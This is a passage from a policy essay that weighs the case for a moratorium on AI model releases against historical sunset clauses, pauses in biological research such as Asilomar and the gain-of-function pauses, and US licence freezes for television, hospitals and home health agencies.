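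Israel's use of its security service to track mobile phones during the COVID-19 pandemic is a less clear example of purpose shift than the gun measure. The tracking had a first term of 21 days and was extended to January 2021, but the pandemic was still going on, so the original reason could still justify the extensions, whatever the policy's merits. Someone who looked only at the dates would probably consider the phone tracking the worse case of mission creep, because its term grew from three weeks to most of a year.

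The scope of a restriction can widen in much the same way. Some scholars cited by Motsenok and colleagues argue that once counterterrorism powers seem normal, officials start to use them for matters unrelated to terrorism. Under an AI moratorium, a testing office set up to look for one danger would have staff and legal powers that other agencies might want to use.

### The case for expiry dates

Gersen does not think temporary laws generally become permanent, and would make them the usual response to newly recognised risks. Part of the argument goes back to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the rule in the US Constitution that limits army funding to two years at a time. Legislators would have to reconsider the army at least that often, and the opposition would have a regular occasion to warn the public. Gersen adds that later decisions can draw on more information, and that fear of a new danger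 may have faded by then. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they must return to the same legislators in three years.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) makes a similar case about new technologies, arguing that regulators who cannot predict what a product will do should consider temporary rules that they test and review systematically. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), she adds that some temporary legal uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society.

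This supports putting expiry dates on AI rules, but it offers only limited support for a moratorium. In *The Innovation State* (2015), Ranchordás recommends experimenting in favour of innovation when regulators are unsure which rules are best, but expressly excludes uncertainty about risks to public health or safety. For a coming technology that might be dangerous, Ranchordás suggests "sunrise clauses", which set out safety requirements in advance so that innovators have time to adjust. A sunrise clause for AI would set the requirements a model must meet before release, and developers could start working towards them at once.

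Expiry dates only sometimes lead to real reviews. Congress let US tax incentives for ethanol, which dated from 1978, expire at the end of 2011, after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, had found that the credits duplicated a fuel mandate and did not increase consumption. But Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Gersen concluded from such cases that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

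Many US states also tried regular reviews, in which an agency would close unless legislators voted to keep it. The Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* suggests that early reviews probably removed some agencies of little value, but the rest learned to survive them and the process became routine.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a temporary law with. Gersen mainly compares it with a permanent law on the same subject, and by that standard an expiry date is usually an improvement. But legislators may pass a temporary restriction when they would have rejected a permanent one, and the alternative is then no restriction. Some scholars call this the "sunset paradox", because a clause meant to limit a restriction may be the reason it passes.

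### What the studies measure

*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015), the best-known statistical study, concerns how restrictions begin. It uses bills from the 110th US Congress (2007–2009) to test whether a sunset provision makes a bill more likely to become law. Because legislators may add sunsets to bills they expect to fail, which would bias a simple comparison, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children a legislator had as a source of variation in the choice to include a sunset. They estimated an average effect of 60% on the chance of passage across all bills, and of about 20% for bills that had sunsets.

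The lower figure better estimates the effect of sunsets where legislators used them. Both figures depend on the assumption that a sponsor's number of children affects a bill's chance of passing only by changing how likely the sponsor is to add a sunset, which is hard to verify. The study measured whether bills passed, so it cannot show how long the resulting laws lasted.

Motsenok and colleagues found a weaker effect that depended on how the options were presented. People who saw only one version of the interrogation policy were not significantly more likely to approve it when it was temporary. But when 395 other people could choose either version or reject both, 43.8% chose the temporary policy, 17.5% chose the permanent one and 38.7% rejected both.

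These respondents also seemed to choose an option more for its position on the list than for its length. The share choosing one year was 12.6% when the shortest option was six months and 32.5% when one year was the shortest. If legislators behave similarly, the first term of a moratorium may depend more on which lengths were offered than on how long the research will take. However, the participants were members of the public, and the policy was far removed from AI.

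US tax law provides the most direct figures on renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)*, 52 temporary provisions expired at the end of 2014, and a single law in December 2015 extended or made permanent all of them. The Tax Policy Center reports that Congress had by then renewed the research credit 16 times since 1981.

Yet Congress has let many emergency measures end. Sherlock (2022), in *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)*, found that most of the temporary tax provisions enacted in response to COVID-19 had expired. The payroll tax cut that followed the 2008 recession also ended, but Congress kept extending a tax exclusion from the same period for forgiven mortgage debt. Nearly all of these provisions were tax cuts, and how readily legislators renew a benefit may be weak evidence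 of how readily they would renew a prohibition.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Israeli parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to a common belief among scholars. This is the best evidence that temporary laws do end, though the expired laws may include some that were extended several times first.

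The evidence on emergency powers consists mainly of case studies. Kouroutakis and Ranchordás conclude from a historical and comparative study that emergency measures with sunset clauses often outlast the crisis. In the case studies that Motsenok and colleagues review, legislators often extended counterterrorism laws without further deliberation. These findings don't give a rate, so they can't be used to set a value for r.

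None of these studies tracked whether the measures widened or changed purpose. Researchers would have to compare each measure's scope and the reasons for it at every renewal, which is much more work than checking whether it was still in force. The figures therefore show that some temporary measures last far longer than their first terms, but not how many of the extensions were mission creep.

### The cases people remember

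People have little reason to write about a moratorium that ends on schedule, while one that drags on for 20 years produces lawsuits, campaigns and books. If 20 of 100 moratoria overrun, and writers record all of those but only one in ten of the rest, readers will find 28 cases and see an overrun rate of 71% instead of the true 20%.

Studying only the measures now in force creates a similar bias. Suppose a legislature adopts 100 six-month moratoria, half with a 20% chance of renewal each time and half with a 90% chance. The average chance of a first renewal is 55%. By the fifth term, about 33 moratoria remain, almost all from the second group, and a study of only those would put the usual chance of renewal at about 90%. The tax figures probably have this problem. Many provisions that expired in 2014 had already survived earlier rounds, and "tax extender" means a provision that Congress regularly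 extends.

Unfinished cases create the opposite bias. A moratorium still in force has no final length, so a researcher who averages only completed ones will leave out some of the longest. Well-documented histories can show how a restriction came to outlast its term, but not how often this happens. To learn that, a researcher would have to list every moratorium that a legislature or agency adopted in some period, however it ended, and follow each one. Bar-Siman-Tov came closer by studying one parliament's temporary laws as a group, which may be why the result was so different from what scholars had assumed.

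## Pauses in hazardous biological research

Past pauses in biological research show at which stage a pause can stall. Scientists or governments have suspended biological experiments four times since 1974 for fear of creating or releasing something dangerous. Three of these pauses concerned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful.

| Pause | Who called it | Planned term | How long it lasted |
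|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | A committee of scientists | None, but a conference early the next year | 7 months to the conference, 23 to official rules |
| Transmissible H5N1 flu, January 2012 | 39 flu researchers | 60 days | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, October 2014 | The White House | Until the government adopted a new policy | 38 months |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, May 2025 | The White House | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days | Still in force after 18 months |

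### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They urged caution in experiments with other animal genes but did not ask for a halt.

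Berg's committee wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms spreading. It set no end date, but it called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to start work on guidelines. No law required researchers to observe the pause, but as far as anyone could tell, they did.

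Around 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss later bred such a strain. The participants kept a few experiments off limits. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

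Critics complain that the Asilomar conference left out the ethics of altering human genes and the possible use of recombinant DNA in weapons, and that the biologists who set the agenda had the most to gain from resuming work. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

Defenders reply that the conference reached agreement because its question was narrow. Biologists could decide in four days which precautions suited which experiment. They could not also have settled whether people should alter their own genes, and trying would probably have kept them from agreeing on laboratory safety. This seems to explain why Asilomar worked. But someone still had to take up the questions it left out, and scientists did not hold their first international summit on editing human genes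 until 2015.

The guidelines have lasted far longer than the pause. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them, after nearly 50 years, with a policy for all biohazards. The new policy would cover naturally occurring disease agents, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified organisms, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). This would greatly widen rules that began with a few experiments on bacteria, but NIH set out the change and asked for comments on it first. The proposal also widens the rules that followed the pause rather than the pause itself.

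### Sixty days that became a year

H5N1 bird flu kills a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, working separately and both funded by the NIH, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the two papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They wanted time to explain its benefits and their precautions, and time for governments and international bodies to discuss what to do.

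Sixty days gave researchers enough time to make their case but gave governments far too little time to respond. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending the pause while authorities reviewed the conditions under which laboratories did this work. The advisory board dropped its objection to the papers in March, and both had appeared in full by June. That settled the publication dispute, but the US government still had not said which experiments it would fund or what safety conditions it would require.

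The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. They said laboratories could resume work in countries that had settled their rules, but that anyone working in the United States or with US funding should keep waiting. The US health department published its funding rules the next month.

This extension was not mission creep by the test of whether the later reason would have justified the pause at the start. The researchers had said from the beginning that they were waiting for a public discussion and an official response. Their mistake was to announce a fixed term when the end of the pause depended on other people's work. They could start the pause alone and could legally have ended it on the 61st day, but ending it then would have lost them the trust they had stopped work to win.

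### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

A series of accidents in US government laboratories intensified the argument over H5N1. In the summer of 2014, dozens of federal workers learned that they might have been exposed to live anthrax, and Food and Drug Administration scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the White House science office paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses. It also began reviewing the risks and benefits. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

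NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming projects it believed the pause covered. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since let ten proceed, five on flu and five on MERS. Even so, the Congressional Research Service could not establish with certainty which projects had ultimately stopped.

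This is the only one of the four pauses during which a government paid for a large, formal study of the danger. NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits of the research. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate absolute risk reliably, so the consultants mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. They delivered their final report in the spring of 2016, and in May the advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight.

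The pause had lasted 19 months by then, and turning the conclusion into a working rule took another 19. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued its framework that December, which ended the pause. Under the framework, a department panel reviewed proposals for research likely to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service found that no other agency had developed such a process.

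The framework may have changed little. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let nearly all of them go ahead unaltered. The article appeared in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, and relies heavily on critics of the research. So few reviews might mean that few proposals were dangerous, as the advisory board had expected, or that agencies rarely referred the dangerous ones. The critics have a point either way, because the agencies that funded the work also chose what to refer.

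The most bitter dispute is about what the pause covered. In NIH-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, researchers put spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. The altered virus could infect human cells. Some argued that the government had paused exactly this kind of experiment. Others answered that the unaltered virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had enhanced nothing. NIH reportedly agreed with the second view. According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, NIH managers referred a related proposal, which included altered MERS viruses, to an internal committee that decided such questions. The article comes from a campaign group, U.S. Right to Know, but nobody disputes that the pause depended on such case-by-case rulings.

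Officials had to decide whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous before anyone had done it, and rely on the judgement of people who wanted to do it. A moratorium on AI models "capable of" some dangerous task would raise the same difficulty. The Wuhan dispute also suggests that officials should publish rulings on scope when they make them, since people are still reconstructing the rulings in that case from emails ten years later.

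### The executive order of May 2025

In 2024 the Biden administration published a single policy for risky research on pathogens, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump ordered the most recent pause. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the replacement was complete. The Congressional Research Service wrote that July that it was unclear which rules applied in the meantime.

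Unlike the pause of 2014, this one came with no study of risks and benefits. Such a study could have addressed a factual disagreement central to the dispute. Supporters of gain-of-function research say that anticipating mutations helps scientists design vaccines and recognise dangerous strains early. Opponents say that the work has not led to medical countermeasures and that computer modelling might work equally well. Without any new virus experiments, a panel could have checked in a few months whether past ones had contributed to any vaccine or warning system.

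NIH stopped considering new applications within two days. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, suspended existing work and gave grant holders until the end of the month to search their projects for anything the agency had missed. The order had allowed agencies to make exceptions if they reported them, but NIH announced that it would not accept requests for them.

In July NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments, and the list angered both sides. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2025), complained that NIH had halted tuberculosis experiments that had been safe, standard practice for more than 40 years. Opponents of gain-of-function research told Britschgi that the list had almost no virus research and was full of bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright accused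 NIH's virology staff of failing to report the dangerous projects they oversaw. The evidence for this explanation is thin, but whatever the cause, a pause that stops tuberculosis work and spares research on SARS-like viruses is not serving its purpose.

The order's deadlines passed as follows.

| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA | August 2025 | Missed; NIH issued guidance on a new policy in November 2026 |
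| New policy on dangerous gain-of-function research | 2 September 2025 | Issued on 20 July 2026, over ten months late |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | November 2025 | Still a subject for a working group in July 2026 |

Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts for NIH before the agency let him go in August 2025, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason to miss the September deadline. He said officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi also suggests that the people in charge were busy with other things, including the administration's AI policy.

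The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), turned part of the pause into a ban by prohibiting federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can still fund "potential" cases if an independent body finds that they don't meet the definition. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The case for calling this a purpose shift is weak, because the reason for the restriction had not changed and an earlier draft of the 2025 order had reportedly contained a funding ban.

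The policy did widen the restriction, though. The order covered experiments that "seek or achieve" a dangerous outcome, and the policy adds those with a substantial risk of achieving one. It also extends the order's provision on making human populations more susceptible to disease to include animals and plants, and it names mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

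The condition for ending the suspension also changed. The order tied the suspension to the "completion" of a new policy, but NIH's June 2025 notice tied it to the policy's implementation. The U.S. Government policy then kept the suspension in force until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that paused projects would stay paused until then. This was sensible, since researchers could not apply for review before the body was set up. But a grant holder who read the order in May 2025 could reasonably have expected an answer by September, and was still waiting more than a year later.

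The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from a University of Minnesota centre on infectious disease, gave mid-November as the planned date. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as awaiting NIH's guidance.

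Opinion on the result is divided much as it was in 2012. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and supports case-by-case review for the grey areas, because no list can anticipate every experiment. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, had expressed both views about the original order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*.

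### Why some pauses drifted

All four pauses led to some kind of rule, but they differed in how long people waited and how much the rule drew on anything they had learned. In each of the three later pauses, researchers or consultants finished their work, or had none to do, and then everyone waited for a government to write a policy. The 2012 pause outlasted the dispute over the two papers by about seven months, and half of the 2014 pause came after the advisory board had reported.

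Officials had little reason to hurry, because the restriction stayed in place while they were late. The 120-day deadline in 2025 applied to the officials writing the policy and had no effect on the suspension, which continued by default. If the suspension had been set to lapse on day 180 unless the White House publicly renewed it, someone would at least have had to explain the delay. But a lapse would also have been dangerous, since the suspended experiments might have restarted without clear rules. Automatically returning to an older policy would have been a safer default, and the government had one available in May 2025.

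At Asilomar, the scientists drafting the terms for resuming work had themselves stopped work, so every month of delay held up their own research. This gave them a stronger incentive to finish than to be strict. The flu researchers of 2012 wanted to resume just as much, but they had no authority to settle the terms. Giving the restricted parties a role in drafting may therefore shorten a pause only if their draft can take effect, and someone independent ought to check it.

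The recombinant DNA question was also easier to answer. Scientists could test whether a bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and they could breed one that did not. Researchers can't do the same with H5N1, because they need a virus that spreads in order to study how flu spreads. Much of the H5N1 debate is about whether the knowledge is worth the risk, which more laboratory work will not settle. The scientists at Asilomar were also lucky that the organisms they feared turned out to be mostly harmless. One quick success among four well-known cases is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests choosing a question that researchers can finish answering.

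### How far the likeness to AI release goes

Both White House pauses worked through grants. An administration can stop a federally funded experiment by no longer paying for it, without a new law or a force of inspectors. The U.S. Government policy states that stopping all such research by American organisations would take further legislation, and it only encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar oversight. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted to hold back their models could not rely on withholding grants and would need legislation or voluntary cooperation.

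In 2012, 39 flu researchers could speak for much of their field, and only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the number of actors differs less than it may appear. But the flu researchers depended on the same funders and journals, and anyone who broke the pause would have risked losing both, whereas an AI company that broke one might gain its rivals' customers. A virologist can also usually spend a year on another project at the same salary, while a developer with a finished model loses revenue every month it waits.

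The biological pauses stopped the experiments themselves, including some that might have shown how dangerous the viruses were. A moratorium on releasing an AI model also has the advantage that testers can keep studying the model for dangers. But AI has no equivalent of Curtiss's bacteria, which allowed biologists to resume work because they were useful in the laboratory and could not survive outside it. A released model has to be useful outside the laboratory, so Asilomar's solution is a better guide to testing a withheld model than to releasing one.

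## Freezes on new licences

A halt on releasing new AI models would leave older models on sale. Regulators have often imposed similar restrictions, refusing new licences while letting existing licence holders carry on. Four American freezes of this kind are well documented, covering television stations, hospitals part-owned by their doctors, home health agencies and for-hire cars. Officials first announced terms of between three and 18 months, and all four freezes ran longer, though such well-known cases are not a reliable guide to how often freezes overrun in general.

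### Television stations, 1948 to 1952

In 1945 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, drew up a table dividing television channels among the country's 140 largest markets. By 1948 it had only 12 channels, all in the very high frequency (VHF) band. Two stations on the same channel interfere unless they are far enough apart, and witnesses at a hearing that year cast serious doubt on the engineering behind the table.

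On 30 September 1948 the FCC stopped acting on applications for new television stations. The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) recounts that the commissioners feared each new licence would make the table of channel assignments harder to correct. This was an option-value argument, since a station with viewers and advertisers is hard to move to another channel.

The 37 stations on the air kept broadcasting, and companies with building permits could finish their stations, which eventually brought the total to 108. Time's *Rest Cure* reported that the FCC's chairman, Wayne Coy, had ordered a halt of three to nine months. Variety's *FCC Tele Freeze* (1948) reported that Coy thought nine months more realistic than six, but the freeze lasted 42 months.

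| Date | What the FCC did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 1948 | Froze new stations |
| 11 July 1949 | Proposed opening 42 channels in the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band |
| September 1949 | Began hearings on colour television |
| 11 October 1950 | Issued its second report on colour |
| 16 October 1950 to 31 January 1951 | Heard evidence on the general issues, including UHF and educational stations |
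| 22 March 1951 | Proposed using the whole UHF band, reserving channels for education, and a new table |
| 21 June 1951 | Decided that it could not yet lift part of the freeze |
| 25 July 1951 | Replaced oral hearings on the table with written evidence |
| 11 April 1952 | Adopted the final order |

Coy's forecast may have been about right for the time needed to resolve interference alone. In early 1949, he said the FCC had hoped to lift the freeze in May or June but would now need those months to study procedures for opening the UHF band (Broadcasting, 1949).

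UHF was arguably part of the same problem. Television Digest (1948) described the aim of the freeze as better service on the existing channels, but *Variety* and *Time* both mentioned UHF in their first reports. Interference also affected the need for UHF, because moving stations further apart to prevent it leaves room for fewer stations on 12 channels. A shortage of channels would probably have justified the freeze at the start, so the months spent on UHF were an extension rather than a change of purpose.

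The delay over colour television is harder to defend. The FCC had to choose between rival systems, and it favoured one from the broadcaster CBS that existing sets could not receive without an adapter. Time's *Color Enigma* quotes the FCC's argument that 40 million families should not go without colour to spare the owners of 7 million sets the expense. Settling colour before drawing a new table of channel assignments made some sense, since a system that needed wider channels would have disrupted the table. But the general issues waited for more than a year while the FCC dealt with colour, and in 1953 it replaced its chosen system with different specifications. Broadcasting Telecasting's *FCC Report and Order* records that by then even CBS wanted the FCC to apply its criteria of 1950 and 1951 less rigidly.

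Reserving channels for education was also a new purpose, though it did less to prolong the freeze. Educators wanted the FCC to set channels aside because schools and universities would need longer than businesses to raise money and build stations, and by then commercial broadcasters would have taken every good channel. Of the 76 witnesses on this question, 71 supported the educators. The main broadcasters' association and DuMont, a manufacturer that also ran a network, objected that educators had made little use of radio and would leave valuable channels idle. The FCC answered that television had much greater potential for teaching. Nobody would have stopped all new stations in 1948 for the sake of educational television, so this was a purpose shift. But the FCC heard the evidence along with the other general issues, so the shift probably added little delay.

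The freeze covered every new station from the first day, but the list of questions the FCC wanted to answer before ending it grew. In 1951 the FCC defended the delay by saying it had to remain free to adopt the soundest table (Television Digest, 1951). This was the original argument, and it would have applied equally to any new question that might affect the table. Meanwhile, Denver and Des Moines had no station. In an opinion that Television Digest printed the same year, one commissioner wrote of areas denied television by the colour issue and the freeze. To finish sooner, the FCC in July replaced most of its planned city-by-city hearings with written statements. Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) put the length of those hearings at two to nine months. Time's *TV Thaw* also lists wartime scarcities among the causes of delay, so some stations might have gone up late even without the freeze.

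The final order kept the 12 VHF channels and added 70 in the UHF band. According to *Time*, it provided for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities and reserved 242 of the stations for education. *The Darkened Channels*, a 1962 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, puts the number reserved at 252. The FCC's first priority was to bring at least one television service to every part of the country, and its second was to give each community a station of its own. The FCC would start considering applications in July 1952.

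### What the 108 stations gained

Stations that were already on the air or had permits benefited from the freeze. While it lasted, many had no other station on the same or a neighbouring channel for hundreds of miles, so distant viewers could pick up their faint signals with large aerials and boosters. Television Digest's *How New Stations Affect Coverage* called these stations "lucky beneficiaries of an artificial situation", and reported that some of their owners were shocked when new stations reduced their reach. In July 1951 the FCC also began to consider existing stations' requests for temporary power increases, about a year before it was due to consider applications for new stations.

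The existing stations kept their advantage after the freeze ended. The FCC let all 108 stay in the VHF band, although it moved dozens of VHF stations to other channels to reduce interference, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. Robert Jones, a commissioner who had dissented from the order, told the *Harvard Law Review* in 1961 that the FCC had designed its plan to disturb the existing stations as little as possible. It chose distances between stations that fitted nearly all the existing ones, which gave each licensee "a tremendous windfall".

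Newcomers mostly got UHF channels, often in cities that also had VHF stations. CBS and DuMont had correctly warned that UHF stations could not compete with VHF stations in the same city, because UHF signals were weaker and most people's sets could not receive them. By May 1954, 127 UHF stations and almost twice as many VHF stations were broadcasting, and UHF stations with two or more VHF rivals were losing a lot of money. CBS and NBC, the stronger networks, signed up VHF stations in most of the large markets that had only two. DuMont, the weakest of the four networks, shut down before the end of the decade. In 1961 the FCC was still looking for ways to revive UHF.

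The freeze was only partly to blame, because the FCC could have given some cities only UHF channels and others only VHF. But delay made every remedy more expensive. Trade figures in Television Digest's *Coy Thinks Aloud About Freeze, UHF* (1948) imply that manufacturers made about 580,000 sets in the first ten months of 1948. By September 1950 Americans owned 7 million, nearly all of them useless for UHF. A moratorium can preserve one option while people it doesn't restrict close off another. The freeze kept the FCC free to decide where stations would go, but set sales continued, and each sale made it harder to move television out of the VHF band.

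### Hospitals owned by their doctors

In the early 2000s, more American doctors were investing in specialty hospitals, which mainly treat heart or orthopaedic patients or perform surgery. Critics said doctors who could send patients to their own hospitals competed unfairly. *Testimony of Glenn Hackbarth* summarises their argument that these hospitals chose the most profitable procedures and the healthiest, best-insured patients, and left the poorest and sickest to general hospitals. Supporters said specialisation improved care.

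Congress halted the growth of these hospitals for 18 months, until 8 June 2005, by barring doctors from referring patients to new specialty hospitals in which they had a stake. Hospitals already in development on 18 November 2003 were exempt. The halt was meant to allow time for two studies, which Congress ordered for March 2005, leaving three months to act on them. One was from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The other was from the health department, whose Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare.

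MedPAC, whose study included 12 heart hospitals, largely confirmed the critics' claims about patients. It found that specialty hospitals generally treated healthier people, concentrated on higher-cost procedures and took fewer patients on Medicaid, the insurance for people with low incomes. California Healthline's *MedPAC Recommends Extension of Moratorium on New Specialty Hospitals at Senate Hearing* adds that their costs were no lower than those of general hospitals. The health department found that patients were very satisfied, partly because of larger rooms and easy parking. MDedge's *Congress scrutinizes specialty hospitals* reports that the department had too few cases from surgical and orthopaedic hospitals for a statistically significant assessment. Senator Max Baucus warned against basing policy on the department's study.

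MedPAC asked Congress to extend the moratorium for another 18 months, to January 2007. The moratorium had been meant to allow time to study the hospitals, but MedPAC now wanted time to fix the payment rules that made their strategy profitable. Medicare paid a fixed amount for each type of case, and some types were much more profitable than others. MedPAC proposed basing payments on estimated costs instead of the prices hospitals charged (Healio, 2005), so that owners would gain less by choosing patients. AAPC's *Specialty Hospital Moratorium May Continue* reports that MedPAC's members did not think specialty hospitals were necessarily a problem and thought they might even bring useful competition. Glenn Hackbarth, MedPAC's chairman, urged Congress not to rule them out before anyone had properly investigated their benefits.

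This would have been a reasonable extension, because unfair selection of patients was among the original complaints. But the legal ban on referrals expired on its planned date, and CMS continued the freeze by suspending Medicare enrolment for new specialty hospitals, which cannot bill the programme without it. Congress endorsed the suspension early in 2006. It ended on 8 August that year, when CMS published a final report and said that continuing was not warranted, according to The Gray Sheet's *Specialty hospitals spared*. The freeze had lasted 32 months instead of 18. CMS could argue that it had kept things as they were until the payment question was settled, but an investor could object that the agency had made Congress's end date meaningless by refusing to enrol new hospitals.

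By then the evidence against the hospitals had weakened. MedPAC's updated analysis that August found that angioplasties and defibrillator implants had not grown significantly faster in markets with doctor-owned heart hospitals. Yet in 2010 the Affordable Care Act barred new physician-owned hospitals from taking their owners' Medicare referrals and strictly limited the growth of existing ones. The law covered general hospitals as well as specialty ones and had no end date.

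The ban was much wider than the moratorium, but it would be a stretch to call it mission creep, because the freeze had been over for nearly four years and Congress debated and passed a new law. The law's supporters could also cite the conflict of interest, which the findings about angioplasties had not removed. Still, the freeze may have made the ban easier to pass by limiting the number of owners and patients who would object. Supporters of a short moratorium cannot promise that a legislature will follow the research when the moratorium ends.

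### Home health agencies

The same 2010 law gave the health department a standing power to impose moratoria. CMS can stop enrolling any type of provider in Medicare for six months if it finds a significant potential for fraud, waste or abuse. The freeze lapses unless CMS renews it, which it can do any number of times, for six months each time. No court can review the decision to impose a freeze.

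CMS first used the power in July 2013, against new home health agencies, which send nurses and aides to patients' homes. These agencies are cheap to start and hard to supervise. The freeze covered the counties around Miami and Chicago. In February 2014 CMS added areas around Fort Lauderdale, Dallas, Houston and Detroit, and in August 2016 it extended the freeze to the whole of Florida, Illinois, Michigan and Texas. It let the freeze expire on 30 January 2019, after 66 months. CMS had renewed it at ten of eleven opportunities, although it would have lapsed each time without renewal. As with Israel's measure on guards' guns, the office that wanted the restriction could renew it alone.

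This freeze clearly widened, but its purpose did not change. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Children's Health Insurance Programs* (2026) defends the widening by arguing that fraud moves. Some agencies had opened just outside the frozen area and served patients inside it, which made the old boundary ineffective. CMS also narrowed related freezes on ambulance companies, exempting emergency ambulances in 2016 and lifting the freeze on non-emergency ones in Texas after Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

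CMS's account of why the freeze ended is less convincing. CMS says the 2019 expiry showed that the freeze had achieved its goal of keeping potentially fraudulent agencies out of certain areas, but also that the expiry didn't signal a massive reduction in risk. Both can be true, but together they don't identify any finding that an observer in 2015 could have used to judge when the freeze should end.

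On 13 May 2026 CMS imposed a new freeze on home health agencies, this time nationwide, and another on hospices. It pointed mainly to Los Angeles County, which the earlier freezes had never covered and where the number of home health agencies had grown by more than 40% between 2019 and 2023. CMS acknowledged that numbers elsewhere were falling. Between 2019 and 2025, Michigan went from 485 agencies to 361, and Texas from 2,269 to 1,893. CMS answered that the legal test was the potential for fraud, not a surge in applications. It also argued that a nationwide freeze would stop dishonest applicants from moving to areas without one. This second argument is a good one, but some potential for fraud will always exist, so the legal test lets CMS keep a freeze in place for as long as it likes.

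CMS has since extended both freezes to 12 May 2027, according to Legal 500's *CMS Extends Home Health And Hospice Moratoria, Expands Revocation Grounds* (2026). Agencies already in Medicare may now open new branches in the same state, but newcomers still cannot enrol. According to Legal 500's *CMS modifies, extends hospice and home health enrollment moratoria by six months* (2026), CMS made this exception on the grounds that new applicants pose the greatest risk, partly because it has no experience of them. That is plausible, although most of the fraud cases that CMS listed in May involved people already running agencies.

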